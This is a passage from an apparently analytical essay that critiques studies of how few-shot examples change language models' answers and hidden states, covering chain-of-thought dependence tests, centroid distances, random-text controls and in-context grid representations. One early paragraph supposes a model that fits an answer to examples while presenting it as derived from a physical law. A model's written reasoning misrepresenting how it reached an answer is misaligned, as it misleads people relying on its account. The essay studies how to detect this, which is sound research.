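Researchers can test for this dependence by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes too. When Jia and Mu introduced errors this way with Gemma-2-9B, the error carried through to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time on school mathematics problems, 22.3 per cent on multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of alteration differed between the mathematics problems and the other two sets, but that doesn't explain the pattern, because numerical changes alone carried through 64.5 per cent of the time on the arithmetic problems in the harder set.

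*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) applied a similar test to tasks on which models with up to 14 billion parameters did no better than chance without written steps. On these tasks, larger models followed their steps more. Hong and colleagues found the opposite in multiplication, where Qwen3-14B followed an altered partial product on 46 per cent of problems and the smaller Qwen3-8B on 66 per cent. This is probably because the larger model can multiply two-digit numbers without written steps.

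A model can also depend on text that it doesn't need. Dalton took ten sums that both versions of Olmo got right without any reasoning, and gave them a complete piece of wrong working. The early version then gave the wrong answer on all ten, and the final version on seven. (They may have just read the answer off the working.)

Testing one step at a time can miss this kind of dependence. Dalton stopped the final version from attending to a statement that used a carry, and this did little more damage than blocking a random statement. The model had worked out the carry in the preceding statement, and blocking both statements did more damage than blocking a random pair of statements.

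Jia and Mu stress that these tests show only whether the text constrains the answer. They don't show where the text came from. A model could estimate a cooling rate from the examples, present it as derived from the law, and then use it faithfully in every later step.

Jang and colleagues did not run this kind of test, but it would be straightforward on the open models they used, such as DeepSeek V3. In the simplified cooling problem, one could change the rate in the model's working from 0.069 to 0.08 per minute and let the model continue. If the model is applying the law to what it has written, its answer should fall from 30 minutes to ln(8)/0.08 ≈ 26 minutes.

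To check for hidden use of the examples, one could replace the object at 40°C with the one at 50°C, which takes 21.2 minutes. Both objects obey Newton's law, so a model that derives its answer from the law should still give 30 minutes. The straight line's prediction drops from 39.6 minutes to 35.8. If the model's answers change as the line's predictions do across many such swaps, the model is fitting a line to the examples, even if every written solution begins with Newton's law.

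## Hidden-state distances in three small models

Jang and colleagues also looked for a change of strategy inside language models, not only in their outputs. They could not record hidden states from GPT-5.2 because OpenAI has not released its weights, so they used the three small models from their log-probability test, which were the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. With ten examples in the prompt, the hidden states for different sciences moved closer together. They suggest that this is because fitting a pattern is much the same computation in every science, whereas each science has its own laws to recall.

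### How the comparison works

The researchers took the 60 tasks from their main experiment, with 30 problems per task, and ran every problem through each model with and without the ten examples. From each run they kept the final layer's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which has 3,584 numbers in Qwen and 4,096 in the other two models. Each science has 12 tasks, which gave 360 hidden states per science in each condition.

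They then averaged the 360 hidden states for each science to get a centroid, and measured the straight-line distance between the centroids of every two sciences:

$$c_a=\frac{1}{360}\sum_{i=1}^{360}h_i \qquad\qquad D(a,b)=\lVert c_a-c_b\rVert$$

Here the h's are the hidden states for science a. The zero-shot distance divided by the ten-shot distance shows how the examples changed the distance between two sciences. A ratio above 1 means their hidden states moved closer together. In Qwen, for example, chemistry and geoscience were 73.2 apart without examples and 58.1 apart with them, so the ratio is 73.2/58.1 ≈ 1.26.

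Centroids say nothing about how much the hidden states vary within a science. For that, the researchers used cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two hidden states:

$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{h_i\cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_j\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 if two hidden states point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over all pairs of hidden states within a science. If the average rises when they add examples to the prompt, the hidden states for that science have become more similar in direction.

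### What changed with ten examples

Five sciences make ten pairs, and most of the pairs moved closer together in all three models.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that moved closer | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Mean ratio, all ten pairs | 1.09 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Mean ratio, the four pairs with geoscience | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Mean ratio, the other six pairs | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
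| Change in similarity within geoscience | +0.008 | +0.006 | +0.009 |
| Change in similarity within economics | −0.008 | −0.006 | −0.009 |

Jang and colleagues don't report the fourth row, but it can be calculated from their published distances. Without geoscience, the average convergence is only 2 to 4 per cent.

In the zero-shot condition, each science has its own region of the space of hidden states, which they say is consistent with the model activating different knowledge for each science. In their interpretation, the differences shrink when examples are present because the model does the same kind of fitting in every science. They also point out that geoscience, which converged the most, is the science in which GPT-5.2 lost the most knowledge-driven answers.

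The separate regions are weak evidence of separate knowledge. A prompt about market prices and one about sediment contain different words, so their hidden states would probably differ even in a model that had never learned the relevant laws.

Outside geoscience, too, convergence does not match the loss of knowledge. GPT-5.2 lost almost as many knowledge-driven answers in economics as in geoscience. If the convergence came from models using their knowledge less, economics should have converged nearly as much, but it did not. The next table gives each science's mean ratio with the other four, again calculated from the published distances.

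| Science | Fall in knowledge-driven answers, GPT-5.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoscience | 20.0 points | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.17 |
| Economics | 19.7 points | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| Biology | 13.2 points | 1.05 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Chemistry | 10.5 points | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| Physics | 6.0 points | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

In all three models, hidden states converged more for chemistry and physics than for economics and biology, although GPT-5.2 lost fewer knowledge-driven answers in chemistry and physics. The differences are small, so I wouldn't conclude that the true relationship between convergence and lost answers is negative.

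 But apart from geoscience, the two quantities don't rise together.

This compares answers from GPT-5.2 with hidden states from other models, and the small models may have lost little knowledge in economics. But the match for geoscience depends on the same comparison.

The examples mainly made geoscience less of an outlier. In Qwen, its average distance from the other sciences was 72 without examples, while the other pairs of sciences were 59 apart on average. With ten examples, the figures were 60 and 57.

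The wording of the tasks might explain this. Seven of the 12 geoscience tasks ask for a new value after "the depth shift", "the pressure shift" or something similar, while only one of the 48 tasks in the other sciences has this wording. In the settling problem, GPT-5.2 applied the shift in the wrong direction until the prompt included examples. If the meaning of "shift" was also unclear to the small models, examples would have changed their hidden states by clarifying the question, whether or not the models changed procedure. To test this, one could rewrite the seven tasks to state the direction and measure the zero-shot distances again.

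### What the examples have in common

The ten-shot prompts also share more text across sciences than the zero-shot prompts do. In every science, each example consists of some observations, an arrow, the word "Answer" with an equals sign, and a number. Repeating this format ten times could bring the hidden states for different sciences closer together without any change of strategy.

A simplified calculation shows how little it would take. Suppose every centroid has length 1 and is the sum of a part that all sciences share and a part specific to its own science, with all these parts at right angles to each other. If the specific part accounts for a fraction f of the squared length, two centroids are √(2f) apart. When f falls from 0.50 to 0.42, the ratio of the distances is

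$$\sqrt{\frac{0.50}{0.42}}\approx 1.09$$

which is Qwen's mean ratio. Real hidden states aren't this tidy, but a modest increase in what the prompts have in common would be enough.

Shared text alone should also make the hidden states within each science more alike, but in four of the five sciences they became less alike. However, the examples contain different numbers and concern different tasks. Averaging over 360 prompts removes much of that variation from a centroid, while comparing individual pairs retains it. The same ten examples could therefore pull the centroids together and push the individual hidden states apart.

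Jang and colleagues could make the same argument for fitting, since a model that fits different numbers will also have different hidden states. The within-science results therefore don't favour either explanation. Jang and colleagues treat the increase in geoscience as further evidence for fitting, but this is hard to justify because similarity within economics fell by the same amount in each model.

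Distances also capture only some of the ways hidden states can change. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models the same texts with different instructions, such as asking for the topic of a story or for its emotion. They looked for the simplest transformation that turned one set of hidden states into the other. The largest part of the change was a translation, which moves every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction.

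If the hidden states for all five sciences shifted by the same vector, the distances between them would not change, however large the shift. Uniform shrinkage would reduce every distance by the same ratio. It therefore can't explain why the ratios in Qwen range from 0.96 to 1.26, but it could contribute to the small average convergence outside geoscience. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did not test few-shot prompts, so we don't know how much of the change in Jang and colleagues' models came from a common shift or uniform shrinkage.

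### What the last token is about to produce

The choice of token is a more specific problem, because the two prompts end differently. The zero-shot prompt ends by asking for steps, and the ten-shot prompt ends with "Answer=". If the small models received the prompts exactly as Jang and colleagues print them, the last token was probably a full stop in the zero-shot condition and an equals sign in the ten-shot condition.

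After the full stop, a model is likely to begin an explanation. After the equals sign, it is likely to write a number. Explanations in economics and geoscience may well begin with different words, but numbers use the same ten digits in every science. The hidden states could therefore converge because the models were about to write a digit. (Some ten-shot replies may have started with words, since both prompts also ask for reasoning. Jang and colleagues don't report what the three models wrote.)

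Using the final layer makes this more of a concern. *Future Lens* (2023) tried to predict upcoming tokens from a single hidden state. It predicted the next token most accurately from the final layer and later tokens most accurately from the middle layers. The final layer at the last token is therefore a better guide to how a reply will begin than to the procedure the model will follow.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also found that the effect of changing an instruction grew with depth. On a normalised scale, it rose from between 0.0001 and 0.01 in the early layers to between 0.1 and 1 at the top. Differences between prompts, including those unrelated to strategy, will therefore be close to their largest in a final-layer comparison.

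The equals sign is also part of the repeated format. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such tokens in Google's Gemma-2-27B, using prompts with eight examples. They treated the hidden states of successive tokens as points along a path and measured how sharply the path bends. When the task was to name countries' capitals, the path through the formatting between question and answer became straighter with each example. The path through the answer showed no significant change, even though the researchers analysed only prompts that the model answered correctly.

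Hosseini and colleagues measured straightness, not the distance between sciences, and they did not test whether changing straightness affects the answers. But their results show that hidden states at formatting tokens can change markedly with the number of examples while those at the answer do not. Jang and colleagues' ten-shot measurements may come from a formatting token.

Whether they do depends on how the prompts were formatted, which Jang and colleagues don't report. Developers usually put prompts for chat models into a template, which adds markers to separate the user's messages from the model's. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the guide to a widely used software library, one setting adds tokens at the end of the prompt to mark the start of the model's reply. The company's sample code for Qwen2.5-7B turns this setting on. Mistral's template puts a marker after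 each user message.

With a template of this kind, the last token would be the same marker in both conditions. Jang and colleagues label parts of their printed prompts as system and user messages, which suggests a chat format, but they don't say whether they applied a template when recording the hidden states. Ovcharov reports using each model's own template.

A template would make the marker identical, but the model would still be responding to a prompt that asks for steps in one condition and to one that ends with a request for a number in the other. Ending both prompts with "Answer=" would be a simple improvement, but they would still differ in length and in the amount of repeated format, and those differences need their own controls.

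It would also help to compare hidden states from other layers and tokens. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared hidden states from different layers on a large set of text-analysis tasks, and in nearly every task some intermediate layer did better than the final one. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that averaging hidden states over the tokens a model writes captures the meaning of the input better than any single token does. For the science tasks, hidden states from the written solution would also cover the stage at which the model either applies the law or doesn't.

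### From activations to answers, and from small models to GPT-5.2

Jang and colleagues caution that the shift does not show successful adoption of another strategy. They take it to show only how examples change a model's internal computation, because the three models are smaller than GPT-5.2. Their conclusion is right, but model size is only part of the reason. Findings from small models may not hold for a large one, and even within a single model, a shift in activations does not show that the answers changed.

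The first gap exists because a summary of hidden states can miss what determines the answer. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) had language models sort sentences into five emotions and measured how easily a simple classifier could separate the five groups using the models' hidden states. With five examples in the prompt, task accuracy ranged from below 10 per cent to about 60 per cent, depending on the examples. Yet separability at the last token of the final layer, where Jang and colleagues also looked, hardly varied. The worst and best prompts also had nearly identical separability profiles across the layers.

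The hidden states behind the good and bad answers must have differed somehow, since the model computes its next token from them, but separability didn't capture the difference. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the failures to the step that converts hidden states into token scores, which did not use the separation between the groups. The distance between centroids is an even coarser summary than separability, because it averages over 360 problems before comparing anything.

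Activations can also differ while the strategy stays the same, if a strategy is defined as a mapping from questions to answers. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) compared instructions with examples as ways of specifying the same task. The researchers extracted function vectors, which are patterns of activation that can make a model perform a task when added to its hidden states. Vectors from instructions and from examples both worked, but they did not amount to a common representation of the task, and the mechanisms behind them only partly overlapped.

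A change in hidden states also doesn't have to reflect the relevant content of a prompt. *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?* (Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy, 2025) tested three older models and found that adding a prompt changed how well probes could classify a text, but relevant prompts did not consistently help more than irrelevant ones. Even strings of random words sometimes improved the probes' accuracy. These models were much smaller than Jang and colleagues', and the prompts contained no examples.

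Researchers could narrow the first gap without access to GPT-5.2. They could have the three small models solve the problems, compare each answer with those of the law and the linear fit, and check whether the hidden states moved most on the problems where the answer moved towards the fit. Jang and colleagues' log-probability test covers part of this, but they report the two analyses separately, so it is unclear whether the same problems account for both results. Researchers would need an intervention, not just a strong correlation, to establish whether the shift in hidden states contributed to the change in the answers.

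The second gap is that GPT-5.2 may respond to examples differently from the small models. It solved most of the problems without examples. Jang and colleagues don't report the small models' accuracy, and those models may never have been able to apply many of the laws. If so, their hidden states could not show a switch from using knowledge to fitting examples. Agreement among the three models doesn't rule out this problem, because they are similar in size. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 would be better models to test, because they are larger, their weights are public, and Jang and colleagues have already measured how examples affect their accuracy.

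If OpenAI recorded GPT-5.2's own hidden states and found the same convergence, that would close the second gap but not the first. The convergence could still come from the repeated format or from the number the model was about to write. It would not show whether hidden states had changed for the same economics answers that stopped being knowledge-driven, or whether the change was related to how GPT-5.2 reached those answers.

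## Prompt length, format and style as other causes of activation shifts

The length and format of a few-shot prompt could shift a model's hidden states without a change in strategy. In a paper dated May 2026 and posted in September, Ovcharov tried to separate the effects of length and content.

### The random-text control

Ovcharov tested 12 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on two tasks in Ukrainian. The models sorted news texts into seven topics and, given the facts of a court case, picked one of seven outcomes. Adding examples made the prompts five to eight times longer and raised average accuracy by 24 percentage points on the news task but by only 3.4 on the court cases.

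As a control, Ovcharov replaced the examples with random text of the same length. Each news item then has three hidden states at the point where the model is about to name the topic: one from the zero-shot prompt (ZS), one from the few-shot prompt (FS) and one from the prompt with random text (rand). Ovcharov compares them by cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity:

$$\text{total shift}=1-\cos(h_{ZS},h_{FS})$$

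$$\text{random-text shift}=1-\cos(h_{ZS},h_{rand})$$

$$\text{content delta}=\text{total shift}-\text{random-text shift}$$

Ovcharov intends the content delta to capture the part of the shift due to the examples' content. For Llama 3.3 70B it is 0.319 − 0.252 = 0.067, so random text alone produced a shift 79 per cent as large as the examples did. For Granite 3.1 8B it is 0.610 − 0.087 = 0.523, so the shift from random text was only 14 per cent as large.

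| Model | Total shift | Random-text shift | Content delta | Random-text share | Change in news accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% | +23.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.451 | 0.205 | 0.246 | 45% | +47.5 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.327 | 0.103 | 0.224 | 31% | +29.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% | +37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% | −2.5 |
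| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 0.116 | 61% | no valid answers |
| Nemotron 8B | 0.277 | 0.064 | 0.213 | 23% | +26.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.219 | 0.047 | 0.172 | 21% | +26.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.201 | 0.033 | 0.168 | 16% | +35.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.157 | 0.017 | 0.139 | 11% | +14.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.109 | 0.014 | 0.096 | 13% | +2.5 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 0.035 | 0.007 | 0.027 | 20% | no valid answers |

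Ovcharov's abstract gives the share of the shift due to length as 40 to 79 per cent, but the published distances give a range of 11 to 79 per cent, with nine of the 12 models below 40. Length therefore accounts for less than half of the shift in most of these models. The random-text control is still worth running, because the exceptions can't be identified from the total shift alone. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B have nearly the same total shift, but random text accounts for 79 per cent of it in one and 33 per cent in the other.

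Falcon Mamba 7B is a state-space model, which has no attention and instead carries a running summary of the text from token to token. Its total shift was about a ninth the size of the shift in Falcon3 7B, a transformer from the same developer. The architecture might explain the difference, but this is only one state-space model. It also gave no valid answers on either task, so we can't relate its small shift to what it learned from the examples. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that another state-space model, Mamba2-1.3B, could learn a new pairing of questions and answers from its prompt. Even if small shifts turn out to be typical of state-space models, they wouldn't mean that these models ignore examples.

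Cosine distances are also hard to compare between models. If all of a model's hidden states share a large common component, they point in similar directions whatever the prompt, and every shift will look small.

### Whether shifts predict gains in accuracy

Ovcharov mainly asked why examples make some models worse. One possible explanation, which Ovcharov calls the distortion hypothesis, is that examples push hidden states away from the right answer, so models with larger shifts should benefit less. Across the ten models with valid answers, the total shift did not predict the gain on the news task (r = 0.20, p = 0.59). Contrary to the hypothesis, models with a larger content delta gained more (ρ = 0.65, p = 0.043).

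These two figures are not comparable because r is Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, while ρ is Spearman's, which uses only the rankings. Calculating both from the published table gives a much smaller contrast.

| | Pearson's r | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Total shift and news gain | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| Content delta and news gain | 0.42 | 0.64 |

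What remains of the contrast comes from one model. Without Llama 3.3 70B, the other nine models fall in exactly the same order on total shift as on content delta, so both give a ρ of 0.51. The control improves the prediction only because it moves Llama from fifth place to last. (Ovcharov reports that ρ falls to 0.50 without Granite. In the published table it rises to 0.86 without Granite, so the check may name the wrong model.)

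Llama is also the only model Ovcharov ran in compressed form, with weights stored at four bits each. Compression might affect how a model responds to a long prompt, and Ovcharov acknowledges that the experiment can't rule this out. For the court cases, the correlation between content delta and gain was similar but not statistically significant (ρ = 0.59, p = 0.074), and the shifts used to calculate it were measured on the news task.

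All these correlations are positive, which is evidence against the distortion hypothesis. There is only weak evidence that content delta predicts benefit better than total shift does.

### What the subtraction leaves in

Cosine distance measures the angle between two hidden states, but not the direction in which the state moved. Subtracting one cosine distance from another would isolate the effect of content if length and content moved the hidden state along the same line, but the distances alone can't show whether they do.

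Suppose Llama's averages came from a single news item. A distance of 0.252 means that random text turned the hidden state by 41.6 degrees, and 0.319 means that the examples turned it by 47.1 degrees. If both turned it the same way, the two resulting states are only 5.5 degrees apart, and the distance between them is less than 0.01. If they turned it in opposite directions, the states are 88.7 degrees apart and the distance is 0.98. If the two directions are at right angles, the distance is

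$$1-(0.748\times 0.681)\approx 0.49$$

The content delta is 0.067 in all three cases, so it can't support Ovcharov's conclusion that Llama "barely processes demonstration content at all". For Granite, the same reasoning gives a distance between 0.27 and 1.02, so examples could have changed Llama's hidden states more than Granite's once length is held fixed. Comparing the few-shot state directly with the random-text state would settle this, and Ovcharov's experiment already produced both.

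Random text is also an imperfect control for length. Ovcharov notes that it differs from real examples in vocabulary, syntax and predictability. A model might respond to these differences, in which case the random-text shift overstates the effect of length alone.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of invented words in front of questions from standard tests. GPT-5.4's accuracy on one test, MMLU-Pro, fell by 2.1 points overall, but by 26 points on the tenth of questions with the largest drops. Which questions were affected depended on the type and length of the filler. The average correlation between changes on individual questions was 0.37 across invented words, random tokens, web pages and unrelated questions with answers, and 0.08 between 10 and 10,000 tokens of invented words. Length seems to have no single effect that researchers could measure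 with one kind of filler.

The content delta includes everything about the examples that random text lacks, such as the names of the topics and the form of the answer. Mistral 7B had the largest gain on the news task, from 6.9 to 54.4 per cent. Guessing among seven topics would score about 14 per cent, so without examples the model was probably failing to answer in the required form. Much of its gain may therefore come from format, which its content delta would count as content.

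Ovcharov also ran a causal test on Llama, blocking the last token's attention to the examples in every layer. News accuracy rose from 55.9 per cent to 59.3, slightly above the zero-shot 58.3. Ovcharov takes this as confirmation that the examples hurt accuracy. But with 204 news items, Llama gave only five fewer correct answers with the examples than without them (114 against 119), a loss that was not significant on Ovcharov's own test. Blocking attention added seven correct answers, for a total of 121. The block was also incomplete, because the last token could still attend to the news text, whose tokens could attend to the examples.

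Ovcharov infers from the two-item advantage over the zero-shot prompt that the extra length helped, but two items are too few to show that. Blocking attention also doesn't isolate length cleanly. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) tested whether small models could find a code number in up to 32,000 tokens of text. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96 to 99 per cent of the time when it could attend to neutral filler, and 48 to 54 per cent of the time when a mask blocked attention to the filler but left the position numbers unchanged. Liu attributes the loss to gaps in the position numbers that never occur in training. Ovcharov's prompts were far shorter, so the gap may have had little effect on his results.

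The visible filler in Liu's experiment also shows that length can have almost no effect on accuracy. In prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy across five models was 97 to 100 per cent when no sentence gave a second code for the same item, and 25 to 52 per cent when at least one did.

### Controls that keep more of the prompt

A better control would remove the feature under test and keep as much of the rest of the few-shot prompt as possible. For instance, shuffling the answers among the examples breaks only the link between question and answer. In tests of two audio models, *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) found that shuffling left the models' compliance with the required format unchanged but made their speech transcription noticeably worse. Comparing real with shuffled examples should therefore cancel out most of what the models learn about format.

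Another control is to take the examples from a different task. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined several of these controls in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, but measured accuracy, not activations. Their models had to count the legs of animals in pictures, some of which had been altered to show, for example, a peacock with three legs. The table gives results for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

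| The 16 examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1% |
| Naming the shapes of traffic signs | 25.2% |
| Counting legs, with blank images | 28.4% |
| Naming the colours of animals | 34.6% |
| Counting, with pictures of simple shapes | 43.5% |
| Counting legs | 54.4% |

Blank images lowered accuracy, so extra length and a familiar format explain none of the gain. Counting examples with a different kind of picture produced about half of the gain. That half could come from making clear that the task is to count what is in the picture, and the other half could come from something specific to animals. A single random-text control would not have separated these two effects.

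These controls have side effects. A blank image with the answer "3" may teach the model that the image doesn't matter. Shuffled answers can also mislead the model. On simpler pictures, Wang and colleagues found that 32 shuffled examples cut the accuracy of a 235-billion-parameter model from 81.1 per cent to 57.5 per cent, but barely changed that of a 2-billion-parameter model. The effect also depends on which wrong answers are used. In *In-Context Fixation* (2026), six models scored between 51 and 86 per cent on a classification task with shuffled labels, but no more than 12 per cent when all eight examples had the same label.

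*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) also argues that shuffling is not a valid control for regression, the prediction of one number from others. The simplified cooling problem shows one reason. It gives an object's temperature after ten minutes and asks how long after the start the object will reach 30°C. In the two examples, an object at 40°C after ten minutes takes 15 minutes, and one at 76.6°C takes 60. Swapping these answers contradicts the law of cooling, because the faster-cooling object now takes longer. But a solver can still draw a straight line through the swapped examples. For an object at 60°C after ten minutes, that line gives 35.4 minutes, compared with 39.6 with the correct answers. Shuffling therefore removes the correct relation but still lets the model fit a line to the examples. If the shuffled prompt shifted the hidden states as much as the real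 examples did, the model might be fitting in both cases or in neither.

For Jang and colleagues' problems, it would be more informative to take the ten examples from other tasks in the same science, as they did for the worked solutions. An economics question would follow ten economics examples in the usual format, but none would have the same function to fit. If the hidden states for different sciences still converged as much as they did with the original examples, the convergence could be explained without fitting.

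### Similar answers, different hidden states

Even with prompt length, format and style fully controlled, an activation shift would not show whether the model's answers had changed. Kirsanov and colleagues studied models sorting sentences by emotion and found that accuracy can vary widely while the separation between groups stays the same. They also found that in Llama-3.1-8B, a plain instruction and a handful of examples could give comparable accuracy with different internal geometry. The examples reorganised the sentence's hidden states in the early and middle layers, making the emotions easier to separate, while the instruction had most of its effect at the last token.

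This reorganisation looked much the same when the researchers swapped the emotion labels consistently, so that "Joy" meant anger, or replaced them with letters. Examples that sorted sentences by topic also made the emotions easier to separate in the middle layers, though less so. Merely having more sentences of the same kind in the prompt apparently changes how the model represents the next one. Ovcharov's random text would not remove this effect, so the content delta would include it even if the model had learned nothing about how to answer.

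*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, a 2024 conference paper, reports a similar result for a larger change, replacing few-shot prompting with fine-tuning. The two methods often improve a model's answers by comparable amounts but produce very different structures in its hidden states.

A small shift can also accompany a large change in behaviour. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), researchers gave a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model faulty mathematical reasoning and changed only the label that says where the text came from. The relabelling moved the final-layer embedding by a cosine distance of about 0.02. Yet in a related test, the model corrected the error 70 per cent of the time when the text appeared as a memory entry, 53 points above the baseline. A probe on the embeddings could not predict which errors the model would correct.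 It scored 57.3 per cent, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. (With only 30 problems, a weak signal would be easy to miss.)

### Different answers, shared mechanisms

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, began with the opposite case, in which prompts for the same task produce very different accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at giving antonyms, for instance, varied by up to a factor of four depending on the prompt. They looked for attention heads whose output, converted into words, describes the task. One head in layer 16 produces words like "cities" when the task is to name a country's capital, whether the prompt explains the task or gives examples of it. When the task is to name a product's maker, the same head produces "companies".

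Across 17 tasks, 73 per cent of these heads were common to instructions and examples. The researchers then took the heads' average output from prompts of either style and inserted it into a prompt containing only the question word, such as "Japan:". Outputs from both styles raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task did not. The heads recovered 10 to 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task, so they are sometimes only a small part of the mechanism.

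The same heads were less active when the model answered wrongly, and amplifying their activity corrected some of the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues also traced a failure to an ambiguous example. The task was to name a product's maker, and the examples paired Siri with Apple and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea. Because North Korea is also a country, the missile example fits the task of naming a country too, and the model went on to answer "America" for the Bluesmobile, a car made by Dodge. Prompts with the missile example weakened activity in the heads for makers and strengthened it in the heads for countries.

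This suggests another explanation for the losses in economics. Examples might leave the mechanism for applying the law intact but weaken the signal that activates it, or strengthen a competing signal. The change inside the model would be one of degree, although its answers could still switch from one procedure to the other. Yang and colleagues mostly studied tasks that have simple names and one-word answers, so it is uncertain whether anything similar applies to a multi-step derivation.

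How many components two prompts appear to share also depends on how a researcher selects them. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* selected heads by how much they raised the probability of the right answer, and found that instructions and examples shared only 4 of their top 20 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Yang and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly, and selected a head if one of its top ten output words named the task in at least a tenth of those prompts. Both results can be right, but a researcher who reported only the first would conclude that the model does something different under the two prompts, while the second alone would suggest that it does the same thing.

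### Choosing examples by their activations

If activations showed how a prompt affects a model's answers, they should help to pick good examples. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, tested this mainly on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of several datasets, they placed each of about 1,000 candidate examples, on its own, before every test question. They summarised each prompt's activations with simple statistics, such as the variance or the largest value, and averaged these over layers. They then compared each candidate's resulting score with the accuracy it produced.

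The rank correlations all fell between -0.33 and 0.33. On a set of school science questions, the candidate with the highest, middle or lowest score was never the best example for Llama-3.2-3B. The choice of example mattered, since some examples pushed accuracy below the zero-shot level. Several of the correlations were statistically significant, so the statistics probably carry some information about which examples help, but too little to be useful for choosing them.

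Osman and colleagues computed statistics on the activations for a prompt with an example, but did not subtract the activations for the same question alone, so they did not measure shifts. They also averaged over all layers, which discards most of the detail, and used only one example at a time. A finer measure might do better, and they suggest first breaking the activations down into more interpretable features. But their comparison is closer than Ovcharov's to the question that Jang and colleagues raise, because a claim about a strategy switch is about what a particular prompt does to a particular model, and Ovcharov's correlation is about which models benefit from examples.

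## Representations that form in context but are not used

A model's hidden states can take on exactly the structure needed to answer a question while the model still answers incorrectly. Some of the clearest evidence comes from a task in which that structure is a small map. Because researchers know the map, they can check separately whether it appears in the hidden states and whether the model's answers are consistent with it.

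### A grid hidden in a list of words

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*) placed 16 common words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then generated a list of words by a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a random neighbour above, below, left or right. The model, usually Llama-3.1-8B, reads the list and has to continue it. Any neighbour of the last word is a valid continuation. The prompt doesn't mention a grid, and a word's position has nothing to do with its meaning.

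To look for the grid inside the model, Park and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each word over its recent occurrences. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. When they plotted the 16 averages from layer 26 along the two main directions, the points formed a recognisable grid if the walk was long enough. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the points formed a ring.

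The main directions don't always show what the model is doing, however. In another test, the words were the days of the week, arranged in a ring in a scrambled order. The two main directions still showed the usual order from Monday to Sunday, so a researcher who plotted only those would have concluded that the prompt had changed little. The scrambled ring appeared only in the third and fourth directions, yet with enough context the model's predictions followed it.

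### Dirichlet energy

Plots are hard to compare, so Park and colleagues also used a number called Dirichlet energy. It adds up the squared distances between the hidden states of neighbouring words:

$$E=\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

Here h is a word's average hidden state. The original formula counts each pair twice, which doesn't affect comparisons. Low energy means neighbours on the map have similar hidden states. Later studies divide E by the same sum over all pairs of words, neighbours or not, to get a normalised energy.

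Suppose the map is a row of three words, apple – car – bird, and each hidden state is a single number. Apple and bird are both neighbours of car, but not of each other.

| Hidden states of apple, car, bird | Energy | Sum over all pairs | Normalised energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 16 + 9 = 25 | 26 | 0.96 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 0.5, 2.5, 1 | 4 + 2.25 = 6.25 | 6.5 | 0.96 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

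In the second line the numbers follow the order of the row, and 0.33 is the lowest normalised energy possible for this map. The third line halves the numbers in the first, which makes the energy much lower without arranging the words any better. Normalising helps by correcting for this. The last line is a trivial solution in which every word has the same hidden state, so the energy is zero but the hidden states no longer represent the map. Park and colleagues ruled this out because the words remained distinct in their plots, and they got similar though noisier results after standardising the hidden states.

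As the walk got longer, the energy fell, reaching its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues took this to mean that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to predict. The timing suggests this, but it would be the same if the map formed for some other reason and the model made its predictions without using it.

### Copying can produce the same map

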